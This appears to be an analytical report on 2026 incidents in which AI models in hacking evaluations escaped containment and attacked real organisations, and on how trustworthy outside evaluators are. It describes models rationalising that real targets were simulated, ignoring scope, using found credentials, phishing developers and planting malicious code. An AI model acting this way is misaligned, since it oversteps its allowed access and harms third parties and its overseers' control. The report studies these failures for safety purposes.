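The open connection was the only cause shared by every incident with public details. It seems to have come from poor communication as much as from a technical mistake, since Anthropic and Irregular had different ideas of how the environment worked.

The prompts made this worse. Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and OpenAI's models were also told, falsely, that they were offline. A model that believes this has some reason to treat a real website as part of the test. Anthropic's prompts also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

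In the Opus 4.7 and OpenAI cases, the fictional company's name matched a real domain. Irregular says it normally checks for such clashes but missed this one, and that models from several clients targeted the domain. In one instance, a model went to a different site with a similar name and found publicly posted credentials. The real domain lacked several common protections, so Irregular thinks most frontier models could easily have exploited it.

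In at least three of Anthropic's four cases, the model couldn't reach its intended target, so the honest options were to give up or report a fault. But hacking tests reward persistence, and the models kept looking. The Mythos 5 case may be different, because Anthropic thinks publishing a package could plausibly have been the intended solution. If so, the environment should have contained an imitation package registry for the model to attack.

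Finally, nobody was watching closely enough. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the tests. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached before its July disclosure hadn't noticed anything either.

Irregular says the incidents were hard to spot because the logs were full of attacks and the incidents usually came hundreds of turns into a run. But checking for traffic to public addresses would have been easier. In a test that should have no internet access, any such traffic is a sign of trouble, whatever the model is trying to do. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the security consultancy TrustedSec, said that monitoring seemed like a problem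 to solve "before offering your testing services".

### How the models reacted to signs that the targets were real

| Model | What it concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 checkpoint | The systems belonged to the exercise | Tried to quit repeatedly, but continued the attack |
| Opus 4.7 | The company was real but in scope | Continued in all four runs |
| Mythos 5 | The internet might be real, then that it was simulated | Continued until the session timed out |
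| Internal research model | It was on a replica of the internet, then that the target was real | Stopped |
| Gemini | The website was real | Stopped |
| OpenAI's model | The site was apparently part of the simulation | Broke in and used credentials it found |

In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It expressed "cautious optimism" because the most recent of the three models was the one that stopped. By September it had changed its mind. It now thinks the models were reckless and reasoned in a biased way, interpreting the evidence so that they could continue. It also regrets relying so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

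The best evidence for this concerns Mythos 5. Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion only about 1% of the time, so it was evidently able to recognise the evidence but rarely did so while pursuing the plan.

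Anthropic also added stronger signs that the internet was real and replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package. Mythos 5 now said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, the same as before. Only an explicit statement that the machine it was contacting was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by that route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of replays.

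A reminder to stay within scope lost much of its effect within three turns. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder had just appeared, but in only 40% when the reminder was three turns old. This matters for any test that relies on the prompt for containment, because a run can last hundreds of turns.

The research model's decision to stop is less encouraging than it looked in July, because the model stopped only about 5% of the time when Anthropic replayed the run from that moment. The Opus 4.6 checkpoint never described its surroundings as simulated, but in 87% of its recorded reasoning it treated the systems as part of the exercise. It tried to abort when its target became unreachable, then tried seven more times later. These attempts are the main reason Anthropic is less worried about this checkpoint.

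Newer models are not consistently safer. Anthropic built a simulated hacking test with no solution inside the stated scope, and measured how often each model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into a third party's system. Opus 4.7 did so in 22% of runs, Mythos 5 in 82%, and the later Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in 31% and 33%, so Mythos 5 looks like an outlier. The rates would probably be lower in ordinary tests, because an automated auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models acted harmfully only when they regarded the situation, correctly, as fake in some way.

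AzerNEWS's *Israeli cyber firm blamed for AI hacking breaches* describes an investigation by the outlet Effort, which held Anthropic and Irregular entirely responsible. Effort reportedly found that the hacking stopped once engineers told the models not to attack real systems. That probably refers to Anthropic's replays, since nobody intervened in the original runs. The companies did create the conditions for the attacks, and a sealed network would have prevented all four. But a human tester who had to find cryptocurrency to register an account would probably have asked whether this was still part of the exercise.

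### One incident or several?

In an account published on 14 August, Irregular said that every disclosure after Anthropic's referred to the same underlying issue, which "originated from a single evaluation scenario", and that the incidents were "not materially separate". Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario.

The two accounts partly agree. OpenAI's incident and the Opus 4.7 runs both involved a name that matched a real domain, so they may well have come from the same scenario. Irregular also says its post mainly concerns the name clash. But if Anthropic is right, the Mythos 5 and research-model attacks came from two other scenarios, so a statement about a single scenario can't cover them.

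The number of incidents depends on what counts as one. There was perhaps one underlying fault, an internet connection that should have been closed, but there were at least three scenarios, seven cases that the developers have disclosed, and at least ten runs. The number of victims is uncertain because models from different developers may have attacked the same website.

Irregular has never given a total. Martin (2026) reported on 7 August, in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, that a spokesperson had declined to say whether clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had experienced the problem. Google's disclosure in September showed that at least one other client had.

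Alan Woodward, a computer science professor at the University of Surrey, told The Record that Irregular's post contained "a lot of marketing spin". He argued, rightly, that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident", since one mistake can lead to several separate break-ins. Zack Korman, chief executive of the security company Embroidery, called the post "full of excuses".

Other criticisms are weaker. Woodward thought Irregular contradicted itself by describing one issue while also saying that internet access is behind many incidents at several organisations. But the second statement seems to include tests that Irregular didn't run, so both could be true. The Record also writes that Irregular didn't say in its post whether the affected third parties had been notified, but Irregular wrote there that it made sure they were.

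Woodward's point about the name clash is better. Irregular blamed human oversight, but also said that the domain was not widely known and that new domains appear constantly. These explanations call for different remedies. Checking names again before every run would catch a newly registered domain, but it wouldn't help much if the original check carelessly missed one that already existed.

### How rare were the incidents?

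Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. This sounds very rare, but the firm runs thousands of simulations before a single deployment. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one incident in 5,000 independent runs is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^5,000 ≈ 39%

Over five such rounds of testing, the chance of at least one real attack rises to about 92%. Anthropic's July figures suggest a lower rate, about 1 in 23,500 runs, which would give a 19% chance in 5,000 runs. A firm that tests for several large developers should expect real attacks at these rates, unless something else prevents them.

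The runs weren't really independent, since four of Anthropic's six involved the same scenario, model and victim. When incidents cluster like this, a given batch of runs is less likely to contain any, but a batch that contains one is likely to contain more.

The denominator is a bigger problem, because Irregular doesn't define an "advanced simulation" or say how many it ran. If it counted scenarios with no name clash and no open connection, the rate in the faulty scenarios could be much higher than the overall rate. Anthropic counted the 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access, so the two rates may not measure the same thing. Both rates also exclude any undiscovered attacks.

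### Irregular's replies

Irregular's founders have presented the affair as a setback that strengthened the company. In September, Omer Nevo told Globes that Irregular had lost no clients and had grown closer to them, and that more people were applying to work there. He said clients wanted Irregular to lead joint research on how to proceed. OpenAI and Anthropic had both publicly said they would continue working with the firm, which supports his claim that it had lost no clients.

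Dan Lahav was more direct about the cause in London on 3 November, blaming human error and time pressure, Bloomberg reports. He said that the isolation controls hadn't been configured as intended, that the fix was "actually very straightforward", and that Irregular had made it "during the same day where everything happened". He must have meant the day the problem was discovered, because models had been getting onto the internet since January and Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July.

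An easy fix is also a weak defence, since a routine check before the tests would probably have prevented the problem if it took less than a day to solve. The mention of time pressure is more useful, because developers share responsibility for Irregular's short schedules.

Bloomberg adds that Lahav published an 11,000-word blog post in August that didn't address the technical details. This is almost certainly not Irregular's post about the incidents, which has only about 2,000 words. The phrase Bloomberg quotes, "where AI security is headed", matches the title of Lahav's essay in *The End-State Fallacy* about AI improving attacks faster than defences. Irregular's post gave little detail, but it discussed causes and remedies.

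### Remedies

Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and reviewed its logs. It promised more manual review, better monitoring, and an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to agree each challenge's setup with clients in writing and to keep rechecking fictional names. Woodward objected that the post gave no dates, named nobody responsible for the changes, and included no criteria for outsiders to verify them.

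A simpler way to avoid name clashes is to use domain endings such as .test and .example, which internet standards reserve so that no real site can ever use them. But a model would probably infer from these endings that it was in a test.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It later resumed them with rules for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

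| Rule for testing partners | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| No internet by default, with a check before every evaluation | The open connection |
| Have the model try to escape the sandbox first, under close human supervision | Unknown weaknesses in the containment |
| Confirm that the challenge is solvable | Models looking elsewhere when the target is unreachable |
| State what is in and out of scope, as instructions | Prompts that set no limits or made false claims |
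| Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end runs that leave the scope | Attacks that nobody noticed for months |

The rule about instructions is sensible because a misconfigured server can make "You do not have internet access" false, but "you should not access the internet" would still apply.

The rule about solvable challenges will be harder to follow. In FrontierCyber, for example, Irregular often doesn't know whether a way in exists. Models will spend many hours on targets they can't break, the same situation in which Anthropic's models attacked real organisations. Such tests will have to rely more on the other rules, unless Anthropic makes an exception.

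Anthropic tested which of its monitors would have caught the attacks. Its new live monitors, which block an action before it happens, caught them reliably. The misuse filters on its public products would also have blocked the three main incidents, but they are useless for monitoring hacking tests because they flag an exercise almost as soon as they process its instructions. Live monitoring of the network boundary therefore looks like the most important improvement after closing the connection.

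### Should models have internet access during tests?

By early August, Irregular had cut off all internet access for the models it tests and wouldn't restore it until the firm had a new process for containing them, according to a source cited in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Irregular still argues that some tests need internet access to be realistic. Real attackers download tools, look up recently published flaws and rent servers, which a model can't do offline.

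AISI provides better evidence on this question than the incidents in Irregular's environments, because it gave models internet access on purpose. Irregular's tests should have been offline, so those incidents don't settle the question.

On 25 July, AISI began an evaluation in which models had to break through three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. AISI switched off the models' cyber filters and let them use the live internet to find tools. The prompt listed the networks they could attack and several systems that were out of scope, but it included no rules for using the internet.

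AISI found 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test. Seventeen involved another developer's models, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of these two, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that the other developer's agent had left in public, and opened accounts with outside services. In the second, it exposed a server containing attack material to the public internet, but the setup didn't work. Anthropic's Mythos 5 went much further. Martin reports that it invented online identities, slipped malicious code into a real software project and tried to phish real developers.

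AISI handled the aftermath much better than Irregular did. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. In a technical report published on 4 August, AISI gave the number and nature of the incidents, named the models and committed to an independent review. A spokesperson said AISI had investigated, found no harm and notified those affected.

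Still, AISI's case weakens the argument for deliberate access. Skilled government testers planned the connection, named out-of-scope systems in the prompt and had working monitoring, yet a model sent phishing emails to strangers. Three days is a long time for a model that can work around the clock, though it is quick compared with six months. The case also shows that a scope statement isn't enough by itself, even if clearer instructions about the internet might have helped.

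Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping models offline during tests is a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, chief executive of Gray Swan, suspected that the field would need new best practices even for companies that follow all the existing ones. Mittelsteadt's view seems right about Irregular's tests, and Fredrikson's seems right about AISI's.

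Anthropic's rules are a reasonable compromise. Tests run offline by default, and if one needs the internet, Anthropic and the partner first try to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of scope. A partner could also copy the necessary tools and websites into the sealed environment. This would keep much of the realism, but the model couldn't look up a bug fix released an hour ago.

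### Reviews and legal questions

METR's investigation of Anthropic's four incidents is the main outside review. Anthropic had signed an agreement with METR by 9 September. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, which both sides can extend. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. It is unverified whether METR has published its findings, or whether Irregular has published the white paper on safe testing that it promised in August without giving a date.

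The legal position is also unclear. The affected organisations never agreed to be targets, and breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in many countries. But most of these laws assume that a person meant to gain access, and here a model acted after one company had written the prompt and another had misconfigured the network. In August, Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not answer Martin's questions about whether any victim was considering legal action or whether the police had contacted them. The Record later found it was also unclear whether any regulator had opened an investigation.

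## How far can outsiders trust and check the findings?

Outsiders can't repeat a testing firm's tests, because they don't have the challenges and often can't get the model version the firm tested. They have to judge the findings by asking what could have biased them and by comparing them with other testers' results.

### The developer chooses and pays the firm

A firm that gives a developer unwelcome results risks losing its next contract. Koivula and Tlaie argue in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025) that this threatens the objectivity of the whole field, since many assessors are small and can come to rely on a single AI company. They compare assessors with financial auditors, whose findings have been shown to favour management when they face such incentives. Arthur Andersen, for instance, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its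 accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

Irregular is also small, and it helps to train its clients' models as well as testing them. Nobody has shown that this affected a result, but some of Irregular's writing is friendlier than one would expect from an auditor. In its post on GPT-6 Astra, Irregular thanks OpenAI for its "commitment to testing and security", and in its post on GPT-5.5, it explains OpenAI's "High" rating as "a conservative deployment posture".

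OpenAI says that no payment depends on the results. That removes the most direct incentive for bias, but a firm may still worry about losing the next contract. Irregular has published findings a client might have preferred to avoid, such as its warning that GPT-6 Astra "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems", and this is more reassuring than the payment terms.

It is also unclear whether a biased firm would score a model too high or too low, because a low score makes a release easier to justify while a high score makes the model look impressive. Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating how dangerous Mythos Preview was, according to Epoch AI's *Compiling all the public evidence on Mythos Preview's cyber abilities*. Security companies also have a reason to emphasise the danger, since they sell protection against it.

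Testers who took no money would still need the developer's permission to see an unreleased model. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes one example, in which the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. They afterwards stood by their findings, but admitted that worries about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

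There is no well-documented case of a testing firm publicly disagreeing with a client about a model's risk rating, so when a firm agrees with its client, readers can't easily tell whether it is being honest or tactful.

### Private tests and approved summaries

Testing firms keep their challenges private so that developers don't train on them, deliberately or by accident. This is a good reason to withhold the challenges and their solutions, but not the number of attempts, the budget for each attempt or the exact version of the model, because publishing those details wouldn't help a model solve the challenges.

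OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 summarises tests by both Irregular and AISI. It gives Irregular's success rates on single-skill tasks as 98%, 92% and 54%, without margins of error or the number of attempts. But it includes margins of error and token limits for AISI's tests. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of AISI's expert-level tasks within five attempts, plus or minus 12.9 percentage points.

Outsiders can infer from AISI's published percentages and margins that it probably used 21 tasks and that GPT-5.5 probably solved 19 of them, because the figures almost exactly fit a 95% confidence interval for a set of that size. AISI, like Irregular, keeps tasks private, so secrecy can't be why Irregular's figures lack this information.

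For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's system card gave a fuller account of Irregular's findings than Irregular's own post, which has no success rates. OpenAI also reported a stronger verdict, writing that Irregular found the model gives "significant uplift to a novice or moderately skilled cyber operator". Irregular's post said only that the improvement was "most relevant" for such people, and added that the results measured assisted reasoning rather than real attacks. OpenAI omitted some of Irregular's harsher judgements from later cards, so it is safest to read both the card and the firm's own report.

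### One firm for several rival developers

Models from several rival developers reached the internet from Irregular's test environments in 2026. A measurement error could also affect several developers at once, and would be harder to notice. If Irregular's simulated security software were easier to fool than real products, every client's model would score too high on evasion, and clients would not discover the error by comparing their scores.

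Using a shared supplier helps make models comparable, because they can be tested on a common suite. If every model scores ten points too high, their order is still correct. But developers set their capability thresholds at an absolute level of danger, so the same error can still put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. The error may also differ between models, since a harness can suit one developer's models better than another's. And Irregular's suites change often enough to weaken the comparison. GPT-5.4's average success rate on CyScenarioBench was 11% in the figure Meta took from OpenAI, but 9% in the GPT-5.5 card.

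A firm with access to several developers' models is also an attractive target for thieves. METR, which tests models for several developers, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys. The key was for public models, so the harm was presumably limited, but a key to an unreleased model without safeguards would be worth much more. Charnock and colleagues mention a less obvious risk, that evaluators could inadvertently carry what they learn about one company's systems to another.

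Developers could respond by requiring each testing firm to work for only one of them. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would stop evaluators who work inside AI companies from working at two companies at once. If developers applied this rule to testing firms, it would protect their secrets and reduce shared errors, but also end most of the comparisons that make a common test suite useful.

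A second tester is a better protection against measurement errors. It doesn't protect against accidents, and may well make them more likely, because a model then has two environments it can escape from. AISI had its own containment failure in July 2026, for different reasons from Irregular's.

### Short testing periods

A tester with little time may miss an ability that the model has. Charnock and colleagues point out that the tester may also overstate the model's ability if there is no time to re-run a surprising success. In a hacking test, missing an ability seems more likely than overstating one, since a flag is fairly solid proof of success and a failure can have many causes.

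Besides building its suite in advance, a firm can test again after the release. AISI's later tests suggest that retesting is worthwhile. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step corporate network range in three of ten attempts and failed on a second range, which simulates an industrial control system. AISI later reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model completed the first range in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten. The improvement from three to six could be luck, but the result on the second range is harder to dismiss because no model had completed that range before.

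The figures for GPT-5.5 are less clear. OpenAI's card gives one success in ten attempts on the 32-step range, Digital Watch reported two, and AISI's later post gives three. These figures may come from different versions or separate sets of attempts, but chance alone could explain the differences, because a model that succeeds once in ten attempts could have a true success rate from about 0.3% to 45%.

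Testing again after release comes too late to inform the decision to release. For that decision, the developer would have to give the firm more time beforehand or allow for the likelihood that the first result was too low.

### What a published result contains

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* shows how much a tester can publish without revealing its tasks. AISI describes the 32-step range as an attack that runs from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. The model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It completed all 32 steps in three attempts and averaged 22 steps across the ten. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

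AISI also charts how far each model got as it used more tokens, shows the range between its best and worst runs, and notes which models had fewer attempts. If AISI had published only the complete successes, without the average number of steps, Opus 4.6 would have looked no better than a model that couldn't get past the first step.

The range has no active defenders and doesn't penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. Mythos Preview failed on the industrial range because it got stuck in the ordinary office-IT part, so AISI warns that the failure doesn't necessarily mean the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment.

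AISI concludes that the model can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them. Three successes are enough to support that claim, but ten attempts are too few to estimate precisely how often an attack would work, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI's post also doesn't specify which checkpoint it tested, which matters because a newer one did better.

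XBOW also tested Mythos Preview, but mostly on finding flaws in applications and on questions of judgement, so its results neither confirm nor contradict AISI's result on the range.

### Three testers on GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5 allows a better comparison because Irregular, AISI and the US government centre CAISI all tested it. OpenAI summarises the three sets of results in the same card.

| | Irregular | CAISI | AISI |
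|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Not specified | Launch checkpoint, and one with reduced refusals | Launch checkpoint, and one with reduced refusals |
| Single-skill tasks | 98% network, 92% vulnerability, 54% evasion; all solved at least once | Better than earlier GPT models; no figures | Expert level: 66.7% on one attempt, 90.5% within five; easier tasks: 100% |
| Long operations | 7 of 11 scenarios solved at least once; 26% of attempts | None reported | 32-step range completed in 1 of 10 attempts; industrial range unsolved |
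| Earlier model | GPT-5.4: 5 of 11 scenarios; 9% of attempts | GPT-5.3-Codex: slightly weaker in tests by experts | GPT-5.4: 52.4% on one expert-level attempt; never completed the 32-step range |
| Verdict | Significant help for novices and moderately skilled attackers; weak at operational security | A "marginal increase" in ability | May be able to attack small, weakly defended networks without help |

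All three found GPT-5.5 stronger than its predecessors, but they disagreed about how much. Irregular's average success rate on scenarios nearly tripled. AISI's success rates on expert tasks rose by 14 percentage points on a single attempt and by 19 within five attempts, but the margins of error were wide enough that some of the rise could be chance. CAISI's experts, who tried the model themselves on tasks such as choosing targets and finding vulnerabilities, noticed only a slight improvement.

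CAISI and Irregular could both be right, partly because they compared GPT-5.5 with different models. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.3-Codex, which had performed well on such tasks, while Irregular compared it with GPT-5.4. An expert working with a model can also supply the planning that a weaker model lacks, so two models may seem similar to the expert even if one does much better alone.

### When two suites disagree

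GPT-5.4's results also differed between the suites. In Irregular's tests, it solved five of eleven scenarios at least once, though it failed more than 90% of its attempts across all eleven. In AISI's tests, it never completed the 32-step range. The difference may be because Irregular's easiest scenarios are shorter than AISI's range.

GPT-5.5 succeeded in 26% of attempts at Irregular and 10% at AISI. These results would be compatible even if the tasks were equally hard, because a model with a true success rate of 26% would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 22% of the time. There is also no reason to think the tasks are equally hard. Irregular's scenarios include defences that react to the attacker, while AISI's range has many steps but no defenders.

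Disagreements like these will probably become more common. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that tests of whole systems and groups of agents introduce more sources of variation than tests of a single model.

To show that either a testing firm or a government institute had made a mistake, both would have to test the same version of a model on the same tasks, with similar tools and budgets, and get results too far apart to be luck. No firm and institute have published such an experiment. They could run one fairly easily by exchanging a few private tasks, which would expose the tasks only to another organisation that already keeps such secrets.

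Outsiders can check whether the two suites rank models in the same order. Irregular and AISI agree that GPT-5.5 is stronger than GPT-5.4, and that GPT-6 Astra is much stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is decent evidence that both suites measure something real, though it isn't entirely independent, because the two organizations have worked together on testing methods and the UK government is one of Irregular's partners.

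A government institute may also notice things that a capability score leaves out. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Irregular's success rates measure how well a model attacks its assigned target, not how often it carries out unsanctioned attacks.

### Publishing the firm's own report

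Letting the firm publish its own report would help only if the report contained more information than Irregular's post on GPT-5.5. A useful report would include at least the version tested, the harness, the number of attempts, the budget, the refusals, the margin of error and a description of what the developer removed.

Developers have been reluctant to give up control of what evaluators publish. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position towards some evaluators.

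Anthropic disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it doesn't seek approval over the full text, but it redacts confidential information. The evaluator may disclose whether there were major redactions.

OpenAI's rule is better than secret editing, but it doesn't settle the hardest cases. A source told Reuters that outsiders sometimes need the very information a developer considers its most valuable property to judge the risk. For a hacking test, this could include how much computing power the model needed to succeed. A reader who learns that OpenAI removed something important knows to be cautious, but can't tell whether the published findings overstate or understate the risk.

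The Hugging Face investigation shows that persistence can matter as much as the right to publish. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. A testing firm with a 72-hour turnaround would not have had time to go back for the fuller set.

### Auditing the test environment

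An auditor could inspect a firm's environment without making any challenge public. The Frontier Model Forum describes "confirmatory" assessments, in which an outsider examines how a developer tested its own model and whether the evidence supports its conclusions. The same method would work on a testing firm. The auditor could check the network rules, read a sample of transcripts, recalculate the scores and compare the budgets with those in the report.

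Such an audit would almost certainly have caught Irregular's open internet connection, since one outgoing request from a test machine would have revealed it. It could also catch scoring errors. It would be less useful for judging whether the scenarios resemble real attacks, since experienced hackers may disagree about that.

Anthropic now requires its testing partners to check containment, but these checks mainly protect third parties from attack. A test run on a sealed network can still produce a wrong score. No independent audit of Irregular's environment is public.

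It may also be hard to find auditors who know more than the testers. In a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express, Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, said that testing AI models was a bit like the blind leading the blind, and compared the people who do it to Marie Curie handling radium with her bare hands. However, some checks, such as whether a cable connects a test system to the internet, rely on much older skills.

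### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. By late November, these arrangements were public:

| Developer | Evaluator | Subject | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Safety practices; exact scope still open in October | Anthropic pays |
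| Anthropic | METR | Safety of Anthropic's systems | "Employee-like" access |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
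| OpenAI | Goodfire | Internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

Anthropic announced METR's access in an undated notice and said it is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. The choice of Faculty has attracted more criticism. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture clearly doesn't meet that standard, because it already had a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic (2025) had announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude.

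The four assessors OpenAI announced on 16 November are more independent on the whole, but they have much less access than employees do. They can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said of employees, "They help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

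Apollo's terms for publication are fairly good. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can use what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the programme but notes that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

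None of OpenAI's four evaluators is assigned to examine hacking tests either. An embedded evaluator could answer several questions that system cards leave open, such as whether OpenAI received an outside result it didn't publish, and how much weight its Safety Advisory Group gave to Irregular's scores. The closest planned work is a second Transluce assessment in early 2027, which would cover how alignment test results affect release decisions. Extending it to hacking tests would be a modest step and would probably help outsiders more than publishing additional scores.

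### Legal standards

The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, which Charnock and colleagues say may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes". They interpret these phrases as matching their own three access levels. Koivula and Tlaie say the Code specifies when a developer needs an independent assessment. We have not verified whether the Code restricts who may choose or pay the evaluator, or what the new US state laws require of an outside evaluator or auditor.

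Much of the remaining scrutiny is voluntary. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 includes independent evaluation but doesn't set out how it should work. Government tests have also relied on developers' consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary, so comparisons like the one for GPT-5.5 may depend on developers continuing to cooperate.

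Koivula and Tlaie favor an approach modeled on TÜV, the German safety inspection system. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. An inspector who also insures a boiler has a strong reason to find its faults, because he pays if it explodes. There is no public evidence that a testing firm pays anything if it underestimates a model's hacking abilities.
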